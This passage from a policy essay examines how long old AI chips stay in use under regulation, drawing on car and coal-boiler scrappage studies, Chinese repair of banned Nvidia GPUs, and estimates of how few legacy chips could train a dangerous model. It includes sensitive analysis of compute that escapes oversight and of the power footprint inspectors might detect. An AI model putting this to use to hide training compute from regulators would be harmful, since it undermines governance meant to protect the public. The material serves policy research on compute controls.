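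Jacobsen and van Benthem simulated a later tightening of American fuel-economy standards. They found that 13 to 16 per cent of the expected fuel savings would be lost because owners kept old cars, especially large ones, for longer. Used-car prices rose by only about a fifth as much as new-car prices.

Other economists have found a weaker response. Bento, Roth and Zuo (2018), in *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior*, used records from 1969 to 2014 and estimated that a 1 per cent rise in a car's value reduces scrapping by 0.4 per cent. On their estimate, the $200 price rise would save three cars in a thousand instead of five. They also found that the average life of a passenger car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s. Regulation can't explain all of that increase, because cars also became much better made.

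The effect became a political issue in 2018, when the Trump administration proposed to freeze fuel-economy standards after 2020. Resources' *Critiquing the Trump Administration’s Analysis of Consumer Behavior* explains that the government's analysis assumed that tighter standards delay the scrapping of old cars. In *Consumers’ Willingness to Pay for Fuel Economy*, Greene (2018) found that the studies the government had cited as evidence had assumed the effect, by misreading cost estimates from a committee on which he had served. *Flawed analyses of U.S. auto fuel economy standards* (2018) criticised how the government had modelled the links between the new and used car markets, and concluded that the government's analysis had discarded at least $112 billion in benefits.

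The dispute was mostly about the size of the effect. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022) later proved in a formal model that tighter standards for new vehicles lengthen the lives of used ones. New vehicles' air pollution per mile has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the 1960s, and they credit exhaust standards with most of that fall. Such a large improvement would outweigh a modest delay in scrapping old vehicles.

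### Coal boilers that outlasted expectations

A business makes a similar choice about a machine whose upkeep costs more every year. Stavins shows that the owner should run it until the upkeep costs as much as the machine earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, so each existing machine earns more and is worth maintaining for longer.

American power stations are the best-studied example. In 1977 Congress set sulphur dioxide limits that in practice required large new coal boilers to have a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler at between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt. Lawmakers expected them to close after a normal working life, then thought to be about 30 years, but over 40 per cent of the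 boilers running in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for differences such as age, size and state rules. An exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year, and it ran for about 800 more hours a year. If 40 per cent of a stock remains after 41 years, it has lost about 2.2 per cent a year. Adding 1.5 points to that rate, for a loss of 3.7 per cent a year, would leave only 21 per cent. On this rough calculation, the exemption nearly doubled the number of old boilers still running in 2018.

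Some owners spent heavily to keep exempt plants running. By the late 1980s, several of Duke Energy's had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. The company would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, spending several times what the whole generating unit had originally cost.

Bialek and colleagues estimate that the exemption accounted for 1.6 million of the 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide that the older boilers emitted in 1998. GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) reports that units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. The exemption explains only part of that gap, because the old units mostly burned coal and many of the newer ones burned gas.

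Not every study finds that exemptions delay retirement or increase pollution. Bialek and colleagues cite one that found no significant effect on the age of printing and paint factories. Stavins describes another, which found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but that the older plants did not emit significantly more. However, *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, an OECD paper on coal plants in 31 countries, found that plants retired later where rules were much stricter for new plants than for old ones.

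Even an exempt plant can close quickly when a cheaper alternative appears. Many American coal plants shut between 2005 and 2015. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, attribute nearly all of those closures to natural gas prices and electricity consumption, and very few to environmental rules. This is encouraging for proposals to exempt old AI chips, provided that better chips keep arriving.

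### Three policies for AI chips

A rule's effect on old chips depends on what it does to new ones. For example, a data centre that is short of power could replace an H100 with GB300s. If a GB300 costs $2.36 an hour and rents for $4.00, then by the earlier calculation the H100 is worth keeping only while it rents for at least about $1.60. If the H100 rents for $2.40 today and its rent falls by 21 per cent a year, as contract prices did before the shortage of 2026, it will reach $1.60 in 21 months.

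The next table uses invented percentages to show how three policies might change the date. The cheap feature adds 1 per cent to the hourly cost of a new chip and does not affect its performance. The costly or unpopular feature adds 20 per cent to the cost and lowers what customers will pay by 10 per cent, perhaps because it slows the chip down or because they fear that a foreign government could switch the chip off.

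| Policy | Lowest rent at which to keep the H100 | Time until its rent falls that far |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1.60 | 21 months |
| Cheap feature | $1.58 | 21 months |
| Costly or unpopular feature | $1.01 | 44 months |
| Halt on new chips | $0.50 | Indefinite, because rents stop falling |

The cheap feature keeps the H100 in use only about two weeks longer. If a mechanism costs this little, a regulator can treat the lifespan of old chips as fixed.

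The costly feature keeps the H100 in use for nearly two more years. The delay could be longer, because customers who dislike the feature would look for exempt chips, and the H100's rent would fall more slowly than it does in the table. But if factories cannot keep up with demand, the delay would be shorter, because Nvidia is probably already charging as much as customers will pay and would have to absorb much of the extra cost.

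A halt on new chips removes the main reason for retiring old ones. The H100 loses value because better chips keep arriving, and without them it would remain close to the best chip anyone can buy. If 1 per cent of chips fail each year, ending obsolescence of 20 per cent a year makes the total service from existing chips about 20 times as large, although the difference would probably be considerably smaller because chips fail more often as they age. Rental prices might even rise, as they did in early 2026, when supply fell behind demand but did not stop.

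A temporary halt does less damage. If sales stopped for two years, chips would become obsolete roughly two years later than otherwise, and owners who had postponed replacing them would do so when sales resumed.

The effect of a permanent cap would depend on what it limited. If a government limited the electricity that AI data centres use, owners would have a strong reason to replace their least efficient chips first. If it limited total computing power instead, replacing an old chip with a new one of equal capacity would save only electricity, so owners would be in less of a hurry. The worst design would limit only compliant chips, because each exempt chip would then be extra capacity that its owner could never replace.

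### Repairing banned chips in China

Since September 2022 the United States has barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Chinese buyers can still get some chips from smugglers and domestic manufacturers, but their situation is the closest real example of a halt.

A repair industry for banned Nvidia AI chips has grown up in China. About a dozen small companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips by July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. One company could repair up to 500 a month and tested its work in a room with space for 256 servers. Another, which had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, could repair up to 200 a month. The companies replaced fans and other broken parts, and diagnosed and repaired faults in memory and circuit boards.

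The scrappage condition explains why this business is profitable. A repair at the first company cost between $1,400 and $2,800. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $20,000 to $30,000 for an A100 and $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100. If a broken A100 is worth nothing as scrap, the owner gains at least $17,000 by repairing it. Used A100s sold for $2,800 to $4,500 on the open market in April 2026, and at those prices a $2,800 repair would barely be worthwhile. The two sets of prices are several months apart, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

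Another part of the demand for repairs arises because Nvidia cannot legally replace faulty restricted chips in China. In other countries, it usually replaces faulty chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Owners in China therefore need a repair shop even for fairly new chips. Repair shops' orders suggest that using restricted products without Nvidia's support is workable, although a company spokesperson called it a "nonstarter, both technically and economically".

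People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that years of running around the clock had made failures more common. Repairers see mainly the chips that break, so their estimate may be too short, and it covers only the time to a first repair. The two companies could together repair up to 8,400 chips a year, but calculating an attrition rate would also require knowing how many repairs succeed and how many broken chips never reach a workshop.

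Chinese companies could also lawfully buy the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. A server with eight H20s cost more than 1 million yuan, or about $140,000. The H20 suits inference, but companies training large language models would probably prefer the H100. Complying with the rules made the H20 less useful, which gave many customers a reason to keep their old chips working.

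Supply was still tight in 2026, partly because of China's own government. In August, Nvidia's H200, a more powerful version of the H100, reached ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. In November, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes how renting abroad was becoming harder too, and the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million. These reports show that owners in China have good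 reason to keep old chips, but they do not measure how much longer the chips stay in use.

### What can hasten retirement

Electricity costs give owners little reason to retire chips during a shortage. An H100 uses about 15 cents' worth of electricity an hour, and it rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. Even if the price of electricity tripled, running the chip would cost only 30 cents more an hour. Power costs matter more once newer chips are plentiful and have pushed rents down.

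Spare parts eventually run out, as Oak Ridge found when it needed thousands of replacement cards for Titan. A government could make them run out sooner by forbidding manufacturers to make parts for exempt chips, much as the end of CFC production made old chillers harder to service. Until then, repair can keep chips in use much longer. If 5 per cent of chips break each year and nobody repairs them, half the stock is gone in 14 years. If repairers save half of the broken ones, that takes 28 years. Owners can also take parts from chips that are beyond repair, so a ban on new parts would take time to work.

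A buyback works by raising the scrap value in Gruenspecht's condition. He considered a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars and found that it would give cleaner air than either the 1981 limits or no new limits. A buyback of AI chips would attract the chips their owners valued least. An offer of $5,000 would beat the resale price of an A100 on the open market but be far too low for an owner in Shenzhen. The buyer would also have to destroy the chips instead of reselling them.

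Fees on old items encourage owners to retire them without the government having to buy anything. Jacobsen and colleagues found that American states and local governments instead charge higher registration fees for newer, cleaner vehicles. They estimate that fees based on the pollution damage from each age and type of vehicle would bring benefits worth about $300 billion, mainly because owners would scrap old, dirty cars, including nearly all those aged 25 or more. Charging such fees only on new vehicles would do net harm, because people would keep their old ones longer. Poorer households tend to own the older cars, so they would pay more of the fees, though they may also gain more from cleaner air. A fee on old chips would fall hardest on universities and small companies that could not afford new ones.

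In the earlier example of the costly feature, a fee of about 60 cents an hour on exempt chips would raise the lowest worthwhile rent from $1.01 back to $1.60, cancelling the delay. The fee would have much less effect during a halt, because owners would have nothing to replace their chips with. An H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour and has cash costs of 50 cents an hour would stay in use unless the fee exceeded $2.45 an hour.

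An end-of-use date would still work during a halt, and the American rule for coal boilers shows the risk of omitting one. GAO explains that an old unit could keep its exemption until its owner made a "major modification" that significantly increased its emissions. Owners therefore had a reason to avoid improvements, and they argued with regulators over which repairs counted. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that stricter enforcement reduced investment in vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on their emissions. A similar rule for chips might discourage owners from accepting a security retrofit if they thought they would lose the exemption.

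Owners would still repair chips until shortly before a fixed end date. An A100 that rents for $1.35 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run earns back a $2,800 repair in about four and a half months. Owners would also lobby to postpone the date. Stavins argues that existing owners have more political influence than the future buyers who bear the cost of a rule on new items. In the 1960s, Californian car owners defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to their existing cars. An international end-of-use date would be hardest to enforce on the H100s in the Shenzhen workshops, whose owners already have good reason to hide them.

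## What an old AI chip can still do

An H100 that a Shenzhen workshop has repaired performs as many operations a second as it did when it was new. Its usefulness depends on what its owner wants. Keeping up with the world's best models takes more computing power every year, so an owner with a fixed set of old chips falls behind. But if the owner wants a particular capability, such as a model good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, better software reduces the computing power required each year.

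### A training run on 1 per cent of the world's chips

Suppose that 1 per cent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents escapes oversight. That is 150,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. In practice they get about 40 per cent of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The 150,000 chips could perform that many in

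5 × 10^26 / (150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or about 96 days.

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, it is 27 times smaller after three years, and about 5,600 chips can do the job in the same 96 days. Meta used almost three times as many to train Llama 3. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, so 5,600 chips would be less than half a per cent of its total.

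The example assumes that one owner holds all the chips, has linked them together and knows the best current methods. The assumed 40 per cent utilisation is realistic. Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that Meta got 41 per cent from its H100s when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, and that Nvidia's cluster later reached about 54 per cent on the same model. At 54 per cent, the run would take 71 days instead of 96. The result depends far more on how fast the requirement falls than on utilisation. The power figures below allow 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before.

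| Yearly fall in the computation needed | H100s needed after three years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 210 megawatts |
| 2-fold | 18,750 | 26 megawatts |
| 3-fold | 5,600 | 8 megawatts |
| 10-fold | 150 | 210 kilowatts |
| 60-fold | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |

Old chips do much worse if the threshold rises over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier training run three years after Grok 4 would take 125 times as many operations, and the 150,000 chips would need 33 years to perform them. Better software would not close the gap, because frontier developers would use it too.

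### Estimates of how fast the requirement falls

Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and these range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The article's own best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

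Many writers use a figure near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold and calculates that a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024.

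One way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the computation used to reach it falls from model to model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version thought that 16-fold to 26-fold was reasonable for the fall in computation needed to reach a given test score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Developers can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at other work.

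The slopes are also estimated from very few models. If two models released a month apart differ fivefold in the computation they needed, extrapolating to a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analysis of its data could produce that figure.

Another approach fits a statistical model to computation, capability and release date together. One such model assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

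Direct comparisons avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a rate of two- to fivefold a year from this and similar comparisons. Threefold is therefore a sensible starting point for the example, but a regulator who planned for nothing faster would take a large risk. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses a range of threefold to 60-fold, points out that controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

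### Whether small training runs get the same gains

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations and including a later change in how developers balance model size against training data gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

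On this account, those two changes explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The gains kept growing because developers kept spending more on computation, which made the progress look like a steady flow of new discoveries. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the conclusion relies on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

If new training methods help less in smaller runs, an owner with a fixed stock of chips gains less from them than the usual estimates suggest. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The better model would have taken 10^26 operations with the 2025 methods, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used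 the new methods in a run of 10^25 operations, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at that scale is only 2.5-fold.

At 3.3-fold a year, the example in this section would need about 4,000 chips after three years, compared with 9,600 at 2.5-fold. The true difference could be larger, because an owner who uses a few thousand chips instead of 150,000 is also doing a much smaller training run. Davidson expects the correction to be small, because he thinks that companies compare each model with the one just before it and that training budgets do not grow much in between.

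Gains from better data may be easier to use on a small scale. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. An owner of old chips could use the same method, but would need access to a stronger model trained by somebody else.

### OpenAI's figures for 2026

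Recent data suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't show how much of it would help someone with old chips. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own files. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

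This does not mean that the computation needed for a given capability is falling seven times as fast, because a company can reduce loss with larger training runs as well as better methods. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, part of the jump came from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once, and another part came from larger runs, which an owner with a fixed stock of chips can't copy.

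Loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems. Kaplan (2026) stresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. The figures are still a reason to doubt that rates estimated before 2026 will hold.

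### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws on work by Pilz, Heim and Brown, who argue that greater efficiency lets more people train a model of a given capability and lets anyone with a given budget train a better one. The largest developers should therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before smaller actors catch up.

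How much time they have depends on the gap in computation. If a frontier developer first reaches a capability with k times as much computation as an old-chip owner can manage, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the owner gets there after

ln k / ln a

years. For a 100-fold gap, that is 6.6 years if the requirement halves each year, 4.2 years if it falls threefold, two years if it falls tenfold and just over one year if it falls 60-fold. The owner also has to learn the new methods. Secrecy at the leading companies would therefore lengthen the delay, while theft or publication would shorten it.

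### Memory, links, number formats and power

Counting operations per second overstates what an old chip can do with a modern model, because memory is often the tightest limit. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The owner needs at least 13 H100s just to load it.

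A running model also stores intermediate results for everything it has read in a conversation. AI agents increase the amount stored because they read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models typical agent requests as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for 1,000 tokens of output. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain the chip's memory, so operators have to move some of the stored data to slower devices.

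A model that does not fit on one chip also needs fast links, because the chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's fastest links connect eight chips in a standard H100 server and 72 in a GB300 rack. This difference matters less for training in a well-built cluster. Patel and Nishball report that utilisation hardly changed as the number of H100s grew from 576 to 2,304. They also report that, as of August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the newer GB200 racks, partly because the links inside them were unreliable. Chips scattered over several buildings, however, would do much worse than the example assumes.

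Newer chips can also calculate with shorter numbers, which saves memory and energy. In Patel and Nishball's tests, training GPT-3 on H100s took 2.46 joules per token with 8-bit numbers and 3.63 with 16-bit ones. The A100 does not support the 8-bit format used in those tests. It also performs about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, so the run that needs 5,600 H100s would need about 18,000 A100s.

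Old chips compare worst with new ones on how many agents they can run per unit of electricity. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed a test of this that allows the software techniques operators use to avoid reprocessing the same text at every step. According to the news site Forkast, a GB300 rack could run 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. A thousand agents would therefore need about 11 kilowatts on GB300s and 220 on H200s. That difference would ruin a company competing on price, but a criminal group with money could still run the H200s, because 220 kilowatts is only about 20 servers.

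The same gap would widen quickly worldwide. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and raw computing capacity 2.6-fold, the rates Li found, after three years the legacy stock would provide 6 per cent of raw capacity but only 1 per cent of agent capacity, even if no old chips failed. The old chips could still run as many agents as before.

They might even run more, because better software can also use more of a chip's capacity. During 2024, Nvidia's engineers raised utilisation in one H100 training benchmark from 34 to 54 per cent, which increased training speed by 57 per cent on the same hardware. These gains are limited because a chip can't exceed 100 per cent of its rated speed, but that limit doesn't apply to gains from methods that need fewer operations.

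### Running a model that someone else trained

The owner of old chips may not have to train a model, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Both gaps are much shorter than most of the delays calculated above for an owner who trains a model from scratch.

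Some open-weight models can already do serious damage. In offline tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one, GLM-5.3, used published security fixes to work out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. There is no sign yet of a wave of such attacks. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

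Ornn argues that open-weight models will keep old GPUs useful for years. Its best example is gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so it needs plenty of memory and relatively little calculation. This probably suits the A100, which is closer to the H100 in memory speed than in calculating speed. Allowing for unused server capacity, Ornn estimates that a million output tokens cost 29 cents on an A100, 47 cents on a B200 and 64 cents on an H100.

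Ornn also argues that many of today's heaviest workloads, including long-running agents and large batches of tests, don't need immediate answers, so their users can choose whichever chip is cheapest. Ornn sells data on the price of computing power, so it benefits from an active market in old chips. It acknowledges it has not shown that open-weight models caused the rise in demand for A100s. It also found that the best closed models outscored every open model in its sample.

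Ornn's and Li's results are compatible because they concern different jobs. Agents that work through long documents at a guaranteed speed need the memory and links of a new rack, while a smaller model with no deadline runs well on an A100. Over time, models that suit old chips should become more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware explains part of the drop.

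### Comparison with plutonium and guns

Fissile material and firearms have only posed a fixed-threshold danger, because an old bomb or pistol can kill without matching newer weapons. An old AI chip poses the same kind of danger if its owner wants a single harmful result and a model that fits on the chip can produce it.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, however, hardly changes. If bomb designers reduced it as fast as AI researchers make progress, threefold a year, it would fall from 8 kilograms to about 300 grams in three years. Britain's 3.2 tonnes would then be enough for 10,800 bombs instead of 400.

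On the other hand, defenders can use newer AI to stop some attacks by older AI, whereas a newer warhead doesn't stop an old one from working. If defenders use a stronger model to find and fix a flaw in a browser, and users install the fix in time, the old model's attack fails and the attacker needs a better model. This raises the threshold for causing harm, so old chips become less useful to attackers.

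A murderer needs only one gun, but the training run in the example still needs 5,600 chips after three years at the threefold rate. They would draw 8 megawatts for three months, which an inspector with access to electricity records could notice. At the tenfold rate, the run would need only 150 chips, which would fit in about 19 servers and use no more power than a large supermarket.
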